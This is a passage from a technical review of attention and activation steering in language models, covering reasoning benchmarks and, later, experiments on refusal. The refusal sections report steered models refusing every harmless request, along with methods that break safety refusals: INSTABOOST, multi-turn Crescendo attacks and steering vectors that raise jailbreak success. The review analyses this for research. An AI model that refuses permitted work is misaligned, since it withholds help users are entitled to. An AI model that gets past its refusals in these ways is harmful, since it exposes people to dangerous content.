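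The final design has the same scores in these comparisons as in the main results, which suggests that Zhang, Tian and Zhang ran all the variants on the test questions. If they chose the harmonic mean because it did best there, ATAR's reported scores are somewhat too high. Choosing the design on a separate set of questions would avoid this.

### Attention weights or output logits?

ATAR normally steers with SPA, which changes output logits, so the results above don't show that higher attention weights would improve reasoning.

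To check that ATAR works with other steering methods, Zhang, Tian and Zhang replaced SPA with PASTA, which, unlike SPA, edits attention weights. PASTA's code supports few models, so they used the original LLaMA from 2023.

| Method on the older LLaMA | AQuA | StrategyQA | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.2 | 57.6 | 31.7 |
| Re-reading | 25.0 | 58.4 | 33.6 |
| ATAR with SPA | 29.2 | 59.8 | 35.0 |
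| ATAR with PASTA | 26.5 | 60.4 | 33.7 |

ATAR with PASTA gets four more answers right than re-reading on AQuA, and one or two more on BIG-Bench Hard. Guessing would score 20% on AQuA, so this model could barely do the task with any method. The comparison also doesn't test the plan without steering, and the plan alone helped Llama 3.1 8B. The result is therefore very weak evidence that raising attention weights improves reasoning.

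*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes a more targeted way to edit attention. Its prompts give each logical rule a label, such as "Rule14", which the model cites while it reasons. In a long solution, the label may be far from the text of the rule. Some heads then attend to the label instead of what the rule means, while others copy between passages with similar wording. This diagnosis is more specific than drift, because a head can attend strongly to "Rule14" without retrieving the rule. The method reweights both kinds of head to strengthen the link between a label and its rule.

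SpotLight provides a larger test of edited attention weights. Venkateswaran and Contractor used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from different documents. Each question comes with ten paragraphs: two contain the relevant facts and eight are distractions. The researchers emphasised the supporting facts and measured how often the model's answer exactly matched the correct one.

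| Model | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

SpotLight improved every model, by about four percentage points on average, while PASTA's average gain was about one point. The gains persist at 70 billion parameters, although both methods improve Qwen2.5 72B by only two points.

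As in PASTA's test with changed facts, the text to emphasise was known in advance, in this case from the benchmark's labels. The models only had to combine the marked facts, but they still failed more than a third of the time. Anyone who knows which facts matter could also delete the other eight paragraphs, which might help more than steering.

### Errors that emphasis can't fix

Zhang, Tian and Zhang examined 300 of ATAR's wrong answers by hand, 50 from each benchmark. They attributed 42% to faulty reasoning, 30% to misunderstanding the problem, 21.5% to calculation errors and 6.5% to bad plans.

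A BIG-Bench Hard question describes a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire isn't, but both do. The task is to decide whether the black wire caused the short circuit. The expected answer is "No", since people usually blame whatever departed from normal. The model correctly identified the black wire as necessary but not sufficient, then answered "Yes" on the stated grounds that anything necessary counts as a cause. It had used the relevant details, so more attention to the question would probably not have helped.

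In one AQuA problem, the model misread the question despite the emphasis. Anna can buy five more articles for \$300 after a 15% price cut, and the model has to find the new price. It treated "5 more" as a total of six articles and calculated a price of \$50. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose \$22.90 "based on proximity", even though \$40 was closer. The correct price is \$9, because the cut saves \$45, which buys five more articles. But \$9 isn't an option either, so no method could have answered correctly. Faulty questions like this one make small differences on AQuA even harder to interpret.

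ATAR might also strengthen a bad plan by repeatedly drawing the model back to it. Zhang, Tian and Zhang conclude that it doesn't, because re-reading solved only 2.3% of the cases in which ATAR's plan was at fault. That figure doesn't fit the sample, since there were about 20 such cases and one success would be 5%. If 2.3% refers to all 300 errors, re-reading solved seven of the 20, or about a third. In that case, bad plans would occasionally make ATAR fail where re-reading, a simpler method, succeeds.

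They also found that ATAR did slightly worse than chain of thought on solutions of five steps or fewer, and better on most longer ones. This is consistent with drift, since a short solution contains little text to draw attention away from the question. However, the length of a solution depends on the method as well as the problem, so the two methods' solutions in each length group may not answer the same questions.

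### Models trained to reason

Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zhang, Tian and Zhang compared ordinary models that used ATAR to reasoning models of the same size and family. Qwen3 30B with ATAR did better than its reasoning version on StrategyQA (79.7% vs. 77.3%) and T4D (85.6% vs. 81.0%). It did worse on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, by about two points each. On AQuA, the two scores differed by less than one question.

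Smaller models can gain far more from training than from ATAR. Phi-4-mini scored 62.6% on MATH-500 with ATAR, while the version trained for reasoning scored 87.8%. ATAR improves how a model uses the text it is given, but it can't supply mathematical skills that Phi-4-mini never learned. Zhang, Tian and Zhang expect the benefit to shrink in larger and more capable models, because these have fewer problems with misplaced attention. ATAR would probably help the leading systems of 2026 less, since they are much larger than any of the six models in the experiments.

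During long reasoning, a model can keep checking an answer it has already found or repeat the same text until it reaches its length limit. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit attention weights to stop this in models trained to reason. Their method, RADAR, tracks how much attention goes to the prompt and how similarly the model treats the same words in the prompt and in its own output.

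1. A small classifier uses these measurements to judge whether the model is answering directly, reflecting usefully, reflecting too much or stuck in a loop. It runs each time the length of the text doubles.
2. If the classifier is confident that the model is reflecting too much or looping, RADAR starts to edit attention in selected layers.
3. It moves the prompt's attention mass towards the level that is normal for a text of that length.
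4. It reduces attention to words that the model has been attending to unusually strongly in its own output, and spreads the difference over the rest of that output.

Across five models, the editing reduced the share of responses that ended in loops by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that performance on ordinary requests stayed largely the same. They also found abnormal attention before visible repetition began, which suggests that the abnormality is not just a by-product of the repeated text. The results support the view that attention helps cause loops, but preventing a loop only saves computation if the model still doesn't find the right answer.

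### Changing what heads pass on

Attention steering changes where a head gets its information. Activation steering of individual heads instead leaves the attention weights alone and changes the vector that each head outputs. Two such methods have produced large changes in reasoning scores.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, developed CREST to reduce unnecessary reflection. They labelled reasoning steps that contain words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often mark the point where a model checks its work or changes its approach. They then found heads whose outputs distinguish these steps from ordinary ones, and computed each head's average output during reflection. After every step, CREST removes the part of the head's output $x$ that lies along this average direction $v$, then restores the original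 length:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\|x\|}{\|x-(x\cdot v)v\|}\,\bigl(x-(x\cdot v)v\bigr)$$

For $x=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, removing the component of $x$ along $v$ leaves $(0,4)$, and restoring the original length of 5 gives $(0,5)$. The method therefore changes the output's direction but not its length.

CREST reliably shortened the reasoning, but its effect on accuracy varied. These are some of the results for models trained to reason. "R1" stands for models that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

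| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 72.5% → 90.0% | 8,951 → 5,584 |
| R1 7B, AIME 2022–24 | 44.4% → 44.4% | 13,709 → 9,488 |
| R1 32B, GPQA Diamond | 32.3% → 40.9% | 7,600 → 6,627 |
| Qwen3 30B, GPQA Diamond | 70.2% → 70.2% | 7,013 → 6,592 |
| Qwen3 30B, LiveCodeBench | 66.5% → 73.1% | 15,307 → 15,317 |

The 17.5-point gain in the first row is CREST's best result and corresponds to seven problems, because the AMC test has only 40. The paper's AIME 2025 results for the same small model are inconsistent, with an improvement from 20% to 30% in one table and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another. The token savings are better established, since they appear in nearly every test. If a model can omit a third of its reasoning and be right just as often, much of that reasoning was redundant, and keeping the model's attention on all of it would have little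 value.

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to elicit reasoning instead of reducing it. They asked models to answer mathematics questions without showing any work, and recorded the output of every attention head just before the answer. The difference between a head's average output before correct answers and before incorrect ones is its "correctness direction". Their method, also called COMPASS, adds a multiple of this direction to the output of each of eight heads.

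To select these heads, Dutta and colleagues looked at the first token of each answer. In one model, correct answers often started with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. For each head, they calculated how far pushing along its correctness direction would shift the output logits towards the tokens that tend to start correct answers, then kept the heads with the largest effect.

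The steered models started to show their work even though they were prompted not to. In one problem, half of 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk each and the other half give 2 kg each. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 15 kg. With COMPASS, it calculated 15 kg and 30 kg separately and added them to get 45 kg. When prompted to reason step by step, the model reached the same answer but used three to four times as many tokens.

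| GSM8K accuracy | Direct answer | COMPASS | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

These gains are much larger than ATAR's, but the baseline is lower because COMPASS starts from a model that isn't supposed to write out its reasoning, while ATAR starts from one that already does. For two of the three models, a prompt that asks the model to show its work does as well as COMPASS or better, so COMPASS mainly triggers an ability the model already has. Its advantage is shorter solutions.

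COMPASS has controls that ATAR lacks. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with it. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. On GSM8K, the model scored 65.0% without steering, 82.9% when steered along the correctness direction, and 46.8% when that direction was reversed. Dutta and colleagues could therefore attribute the improvement to a particular direction in particular heads. A comparable test for attention steering would emphasise the question, a random passage and a misleading passage in turn, with equal strength, and have the model write the same kind of solution each time.

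## Experiments on refusals with an emphasised instruction

Whether a model should refuse a request can depend on its instructions, because an operator may forbid topics that other services allow. Researchers have used attention steering to emphasise both instructions to refuse and instructions to comply. Refusal rates usually changed in the direction the instruction called for, but the size of the change varied widely. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests often refused a larger share of harmless ones too.

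### A rule to refuse, emphasised with SpotLight

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on two sets of requests. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful requests, some of them disguised as fiction or research, and 210 harmless ones. CoCoNot has 3,136 harmful and 379 harmless ones. Many of the harmless requests, such as a question about how to kidnap an audience's attention in a speech, resemble harmful ones.

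For each set, they wrote a system prompt that listed forbidden topics. The model had to reply "I cannot answer" to any request on those topics and answer everything else as usual. SpotLight emphasised this rule, with the same target mass of 0.1 as in their other tests.

General refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model declines in any words. Exact refusal is the share it declines using the prescribed sentence, so every exact refusal also counts as a general one. The table shows how much SpotLight raised each share.

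| Requests and model | General refusal | Exact refusal |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, average | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| WildJailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 28.3% |
| WildJailbreak, Qwen2.5 72B | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| CoCoNot, average | 4% | 10% |
| CoCoNot, Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 22% |
| CoCoNot, Llama 3.1 70B | about 3% | about 3% |

Venkateswaran and Contractor don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Their averages for instruction following were relative. If these are too, a model that refused 70% of harmful requests without steering would refuse about 74% after a gain of 6.2%.

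Exact refusal usually improved more than general refusal, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of that model's new exact refusals probably replaced refusals in its own words. Such replacements help an operator whose software looks for a fixed phrase, but they don't prevent any harmful answers.

The forbidden topics for WildJailbreak also included politics, health and invented stories, which safety training doesn't normally stop a model from discussing. The test therefore mostly measures how well a model obeys a rule in its system prompt. It is weaker evidence about refusals that come from training.

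At this strength, SpotLight had little effect on how often models answered harmless requests. The share answered rose by 2% on average on WildJailbreak, with small drops for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and fell by 2% on average on CoCoNot. These averages amount to about four requests in WildJailbreak and eight in CoCoNot, too few to show a clear change in either direction.

Steering didn't make the answers to harmless requests noticeably worse. A reward model scored the steered reply higher than the unsteered one in 48% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 55% for Granite 3.1 8B and 78% for Qwen2.5 7B.

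### When a model refuses everything

PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request in WildJailbreak. A high refusal rate on harmful requests is therefore little evidence that these two models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones under PASTA. On CoCoNot, PASTA slightly beat SpotLight at general refusal on some models, including Qwen2.5 7B, but Qwen2.5 7B over-refused there too.

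On IFEval, by contrast, PASTA raised the same two models' scores by only two or three points with the same number of steered heads, so steering that has a mild effect on one test can have an extreme effect on another.

The structure of the rule may explain much of this. It contains both a reply and a condition for giving it, and the model can check the condition only by looking at the request, which is outside the emphasised span. In the heads it steers, PASTA reduces attention to the request by a factor of 100 relative to the rule. The model may then attend strongly to the words "I cannot answer" but too weakly to the request to tell whether that reply applies. This would be over-focus, although the experiment didn't test the explanation directly.

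SpotLight has a similar problem at higher strengths. When Venkateswaran and Contractor raised the target mass, two models refused more of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak but answered notably fewer of the harmless ones. Scores on IFEval stayed fairly stable as the target changed. IFEval's instructions apply to every prompt that contains them, so the benchmark can't show when a model applies a rule where it shouldn't. An operator who tuned the strength on a benchmark like IFEval would therefore not detect over-refusal.

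Two models did better on WildJailbreak when the rule came before the request than when it came after, and SpotLight improved results in both positions.

### A safety instruction on Phi-3 Mini

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) also found that PASTA caused a lot of over-refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training. The paper mainly studies a form of activation steering that uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features that researchers can raise or lower individually. It includes PASTA for comparison.

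PASTA emphasised a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety before responding. It steered 64 attention heads, which O'Brien and colleagues chose by profiling on toxicity alone.

The experiments measured refusals on two sets of prompts. WildGuard includes role-play and hypothetical scenarios meant to trick a model. XSTest has plain questions, some of which are harmless but contain alarming words. The experiments also included three general benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions).

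| Phi-3 Mini | No instruction | Safety instruction | Instruction with PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 91.6% |
| WildGuard, harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 56.4% |
| XSTest, harmful prompts refused | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 71.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 56.3% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 63.8% |
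| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 69.1% |

The fairest baseline for PASTA is the same instruction without it. Against that baseline, PASTA raised refusals of harmful prompts on WildGuard by 22 points and refusals of harmless ones by 38. On XSTest, the increases were 2 and 16 points.

A model can refuse more harmless prompts because it is more inclined to refuse in general, or because it has become worse at telling the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these:

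$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. If a model becomes more inclined to refuse but distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, $H$ and $F$ both rise while $d'$ stays the same.

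On WildGuard, $d'$ is 1.76 with no instruction, 1.42 with the instruction and 1.22 with PASTA. On XSTest, it is 2.10, 1.68 and 1.60. By this rough measure, the instruction caused most of the loss in discrimination, and PASTA mainly made the model more inclined to refuse.

PASTA's effect on the general benchmarks is harder to justify. The safety instruction alone barely changed the scores on MMLU and GSM8K, but emphasising it with PASTA lowered them by about 12 and 14 points. There is no obvious reason for a model to refuse school arithmetic, so over-focus is a more likely cause than refusal. The steered heads may attend to the safety instruction instead of the numbers in the question.

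Activation steering had similar drawbacks. At the weaker of its two main settings, Phi-3 Mini refused 90.7% of the harmful WildGuard prompts, about as many as with PASTA, and 40.6% of the harmless ones, fewer than with PASTA. Accuracy fell to 58.6% on MMLU and 70.0% on GSM8K. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmarks with this kind of steering, so a model steered towards refusal can lose accuracy without refusing to answer.

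### An attacker that responds to refusals

The tests above give the model one request at a time. O'Brien and colleagues also used Crescendo, an attack in which a second language model talks to the target for up to ten turns. The second model starts with harmless questions, moves gradually towards a harmful request, and can backtrack when the target refuses. The researchers ran 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics and counted an attack as successful if the target produced the harmful content in at least one turn.

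| Attack success rate | No instruction | Safety instruction | Instruction with PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapon | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Vaccine misinformation | 21.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Denial of pay discrimination | 23.7% | 28.6% | 50.0% |
| Malware | 79.8% | 7.8% | 96.8% |
| Extremist manifesto | 66.7% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| Average | 55.9% | 29.4% | 67.7% |

The safety instruction roughly halved the average attack success rate, but when PASTA emphasised it, attacks succeeded more often than with no instruction. The change on malware, from 7.8% to 96.8%, is far too large to attribute to chance in about 100 conversations.

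The cause is unclear. If the steering code had failed to run, the results should have matched those for the plain instruction. If the system prompt had dropped out of the conversation, they should have matched those with no instruction, which are closer but still lower on four of the five topics. Another possible cause is that the steered heads attended too little to the conversation. A gradual attack is easier to recognise from several turns together, and PASTA reduces attention to all of them.

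The experiment tested one small model against one automated attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the exact success rates to change as the attack software develops. Crescendo adapts to the target's replies but has no information about the steering, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often. Still, the result is a serious warning against relying on tests that use single requests. With PASTA, Phi-3 Mini refused 92% of harmful WildGuard prompts but complied in two thirds of the Crescendo conversations.

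### Emphasising an instruction to comply

Guardieiro and colleagues also tested the opposite direction by emphasising an instruction to comply with harmful requests despite the model's safety training. The requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged whether each reply was harmful. In the table, "success" means a harmful reply and is scored from 0 to 1.

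| Method | Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | Llama-3-8B, JailbreakBench | Llama-3-8B, average | Gemma-7B, AdvBench | Gemma-7B, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Instruction only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| PASTA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| SpotLight | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| INSTABOOST | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.594 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

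The averages for Llama-3-8B are consistent with a test of 160 requests, which would mean 95 harmful replies with INSTABOOST, four with SpotLight, and none with PASTA or the plain instruction. Gemma-7B was slightly more compliant before steering, and PASTA had a small effect on it.

An instruction that had no effect by itself therefore led to harmful replies more than half the time once INSTABOOST raised the attention on it. The model may have been giving the instruction too little weight before and followed it once it was boosted. But boosting the instruction also takes attention from the request, including the words that make it harmful, so the model might fail to refuse because it no longer detects the harm, regardless of the instruction's content. Researchers could test between these explanations by boosting an unrelated instruction by the same amount.

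Activation steering with a random vector scored 0.825 on Llama-3-8B, higher than INSTABOOST and every other method in the comparison. This adds to the doubt because a random vector contains no instruction to comply. If the figure is correct, many kinds of disturbance to the model can break its refusals, and INSTABOOST may have succeeded partly because it also disturbs the model.

The 0.825 needs checking, though. It appears only in a summary table, without a breakdown by dataset. In the same table, the results for one activation steering method, PCDiff, are identical to those for another, DiffMean, and contradict the paper's detailed results.

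It is also unclear how much real help the harmful replies contained. In the two examples that Guardieiro and colleagues publish, one from each collection, the model steered with INSTABOOST spoke as a person who had the harmful intention or problem, and the published text doesn't include what the user asked for. A classifier could reasonably flag such a reply, but the reply would be of little use to someone planning harm. Human graders could distinguish such replies from useful harmful answers, and the rate of useful ones might turn out to be well below 0.594.

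Llama-3-8B's output stayed fluent, scoring 1.85 out of 2 on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Gemma-7B's fluency fell from about 1.9 without an instruction to 1.37 on AdvBench and 1.45 on JailbreakBench. These tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how the same emphasis affects answers to harmless requests.

Writing about activation steering, O'Brien and colleagues point out that people with access to a model's weights can already remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. This applies equally to attention steering, so the risk from INSTABOOST mainly concerns models with public weights.

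### Toxic text and the limits of emphasis

Guardieiro and colleagues also tested an instruction that agrees with safety training. They collected 100 sentence openings that had led to toxic continuations and instructed the model to complete them politely. They used an automated toxicity score to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.05 | 0.21 |
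| Instruction only | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| PASTA | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| SpotLight | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| INSTABOOST | 0.62 | 0.54 |

None of the attention methods clearly beats the plain instruction. SpotLight leads on Gemma-7B by a single sentence, and the margins of error are about 0.10. The paper describes INSTABOOST as never harming the performance of the plain instruction. Here, INSTABOOST scores slightly lower than the plain instruction on both models, but the differences are too small to establish harm.

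One published example suggests why more attention to the instruction didn't help. With the plain instruction, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not create content that is "toxic, disrespectful, or positive", then repeated the offensive opening. It made the same garbled statement with INSTABOOST. The model had evidently picked up the instruction but misinterpreted it, and more attention to the instruction can't correct that error.

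The toxicity score also can't distinguish a polite completion from a polite refusal. In PASTA's example for the same sentence, the model refuses to complete it. A method that made the model decline every sentence would score very well, as it would in a refusal test with no harmless requests.

### Direction, strength and choice of heads

PASTA and SpotLight both increased refusals when the emphasised instruction called for refusal, but they had almost no effect on Llama-3-8B when it called for compliance. The theory of rule competition treats both instructions alike, but it leaves out safety training, which favours refusal over compliance. The results fit the idea that moderate emphasis works best when the instruction matches what a model already tends to do, and that overcoming its training takes stronger emphasis. The comparison is only rough, however, because the two kinds of experiment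 used different models, requests and instructions.

Guardieiro and colleagues tuned INSTABOOST's strength for each task, tuned SpotLight over a range that allowed only moderate targets, and kept PASTA at one fixed setting, so the three methods may have given the instruction very different amounts of attention. INSTABOOST's much larger effect therefore doesn't prove that adding a constant bias is inherently better than setting a target.

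PASTA's effects depend heavily on the selected heads and the task. One selection made two models refuse every harmless request in WildJailbreak, another made Phi-3 Mini refuse more than half of the harmless requests in WildGuard, and a third left Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests intact when the instruction was to comply. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, one set of heads made GPT-J's answers much worse and another improved them. The negative effects on Phi-3 Mini therefore cannot be assumed to hold for every choice of heads.

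Head profiling can contribute to over-refusal. If it scores only replies to harmful requests, it favours any head that makes the model refuse more, including heads that make it refuse everything. Scoring replies to harmless requests as well would help to exclude those heads, and would need little compute compared with the rest of the profiling.

These experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier. The largest was Qwen2.5 72B, in the SpotLight tests. The attempts to override safety training used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Frontier models have different and often more extensive safety training, and many reason at length before they answer. They might resist an emphasised instruction to comply better than Llama-3-8B did, but they could also refuse a wider range of harmless tasks that they would otherwise do if an operator emphasises a refusal rule too strongly.

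## Unintended changes in refusal: evidence from activation steering

A developer who steers attention towards the user's question to improve reasoning may also change how often the model refuses, even without emphasising any rule about refusal. A limited search found no experiment that tests this directly, and the benchmarks used for ATAR contain no harmful requests. The closest evidence comes from activation steering, where several experiments measured refusals after steering a model for another purpose.

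### How emphasis on the question could dilute a rule

Suppose a head gives 0.10 of its attention to the system prompt, 0.20 to the question and 0.70 to the rest of the text. Multiplying the question's weight by five raises it to 1.00, so the three weights add up to 1.80. Dividing by this total leaves the system prompt with about 0.056, a little over half its original share.

| Attention mass | Before steering | Question × 5 | Question × 5, system prompt × 1.9 |
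|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.10 |
| Question | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Everything else | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

How much attention the system prompt loses depends on the method. With PASTA's factor of 100, its share in a steered head would fall to about 0.005. SpotLight with a target of 0.1 would change nothing here, because the question already has 0.20. ATAR normally changes output logits, so it wouldn't take any attention from the system prompt.

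Refusals may not fall when the system prompt receives a smaller share of attention, because the question can also push the model towards refusing. Suppose that, per unit of attention, the system prompt pushes the head's output towards refusal with a strength of 2, an openly harmful question with a strength of 3, and everything else with a strength of 0. Steering then raises the total push from 0.8 to about 1.8.

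Now suppose the question is about medicine, which only the operator's rule forbids, and the question itself adds no push toward refusal. Steering then cuts the total push from 0.20 to 0.11. These strengths are invented, but the calculation suggests that emphasizing the question could strengthen refusals that come from safety training and weaken those that come from the system prompt.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives some support to the idea that emphasis could help a model recognise harm. In one experiment on Qwen2, steering only the tokens of the request had almost no effect along a refusal direction, but it did have an effect along a separate harmfulness direction. This may be because the model forms its refusal at later tokens, after it has read the request. Those tokens get information about the request through attention, so more attention to the request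 might help. But if the emphasised text includes wording that disguises a harmful request, attention steering emphasises that wording too.

### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests, average its activations for each kind, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing the direction makes it answer harmful ones.

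A single direction doesn't seem to control every kind of refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. One direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, and adding more directions made little difference. When the prompt instructed the model to refuse every request, even five directions did not control the refusals reliably.

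This matters for the dilution example because that example concerns a rule in the system prompt, and experiments that use the refusal direction from safety training may provide little evidence about such rules.

### Side effects of steering for other purposes

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors of the kind a developer might add to make a model more useful. One made models more willing to comply with requests, and the other made them write JSON. The researchers derived both vectors from harmless prompts and tested them on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

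Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B and from 2% to 0% in Llama-3-8B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Steering made all three models more likely to answer harmful requests. The tests used 400 such requests, both as written and with automated attacks that keep revising a request in response to the model's replies. Success rates reached nearly 99% in some cases, even though the attackers could not control the steering. The attacks contributed to that figure, so it overstates the effect of steering alone.

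Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect largely to the first few tokens of the reply. A refusal often starts with an apology, while a JSON reply often starts with a bracket. Once a model has started to answer, it tends to continue. If this is right, emphasising a JSON instruction with attention steering could also weaken refusals, and so could asking for JSON without steering.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to reduce over-refusal without this side effect. They tested five methods on four models, and derived the steering vectors using harmful requests that the model should refuse. One method, partial orthogonalization, finds a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts the part it shares with the direction for justified refusals, and removes what is left from the model's activations.

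These are the results for partial orthogonalization. "Lookalikes" are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a safety classifier judged which replies were safe.

| Model | Lookalikes answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies when a jailbreak is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
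| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

This steering made all four models easier to jailbreak, though testing only plain harmful requests would have made it look safe. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K also stayed within four points of the originals. The other methods had the same effect on jailbreaks. In each of the 20 combinations of model and method, the share of safe replies under attack fell by between 5 and 30 points.

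Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the models' activations. A jailbreak moves a harmful request close to the region that harmless requests occupy, so steering that makes the model more compliant in that region affects both kinds of request.

That steering was aimed at refusals, so its effect on other refusals is not very surprising. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, instead used vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Without a template, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, it often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 and a fall of 50.

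The trait poorly predicted how steering affected attacks. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful. The cosine of the angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made attacks more successful.

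In five of the six models, the cosine accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation in the vectors' effects under one of the templates, but in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, it accounted for only 2%. The reported statistics for that model imply a sample of about nine vectors, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed it. From each steering vector $v$ they subtracted the part that lies along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$, which has length 1:

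$$v^{\perp}=v-(v\cdot\hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For $v=(-3,4)$ and $\hat{r}=(1,0)$, the cosine is −0.6, and the subtraction leaves $(0,4)$, which is perpendicular to the refusal direction.

Editing the vectors shrank the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model, whereas it would have eliminated the change if the overlap were the whole cause. The researchers suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore what the edit removed. The cosine may also partly reflect something else, such as a general tendency to agree with the user, which affects safety in a different way.

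### Do steering vectors work through attention weights?

These side effects would be a good guide to attention steering if the steering vectors changed refusals by redirecting attention. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested whether they do. At each step of a reply, they saved the model's attention weights from a run without steering, then ran it with steering but forced it to use the saved weights. In a separate test, they did the same with the value vectors.

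The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests when steered away from refusal.

| Model | Ordinary steering | Attention weights frozen | Value vectors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 70% | 33% |

They also steered the models to refuse harmless requests. Averaged over both tests, freezing the attention weights reduced the effect of steering by about 9 percentage points, and freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64. The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, and much less by changing which tokens they take it from.

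This weakens the analogy considerably, because attention steering does the reverse. It changes the attention weights and leaves the value vectors in the steered layer alone. A vector that makes a model easier to jailbreak may therefore have no counterpart in attention steering. However, the experiment doesn't show that a model still refuses when its attention weights are deliberately changed. INSTABOOST's success with an instruction to comply suggests that a strong enough change can stop it from refusing.

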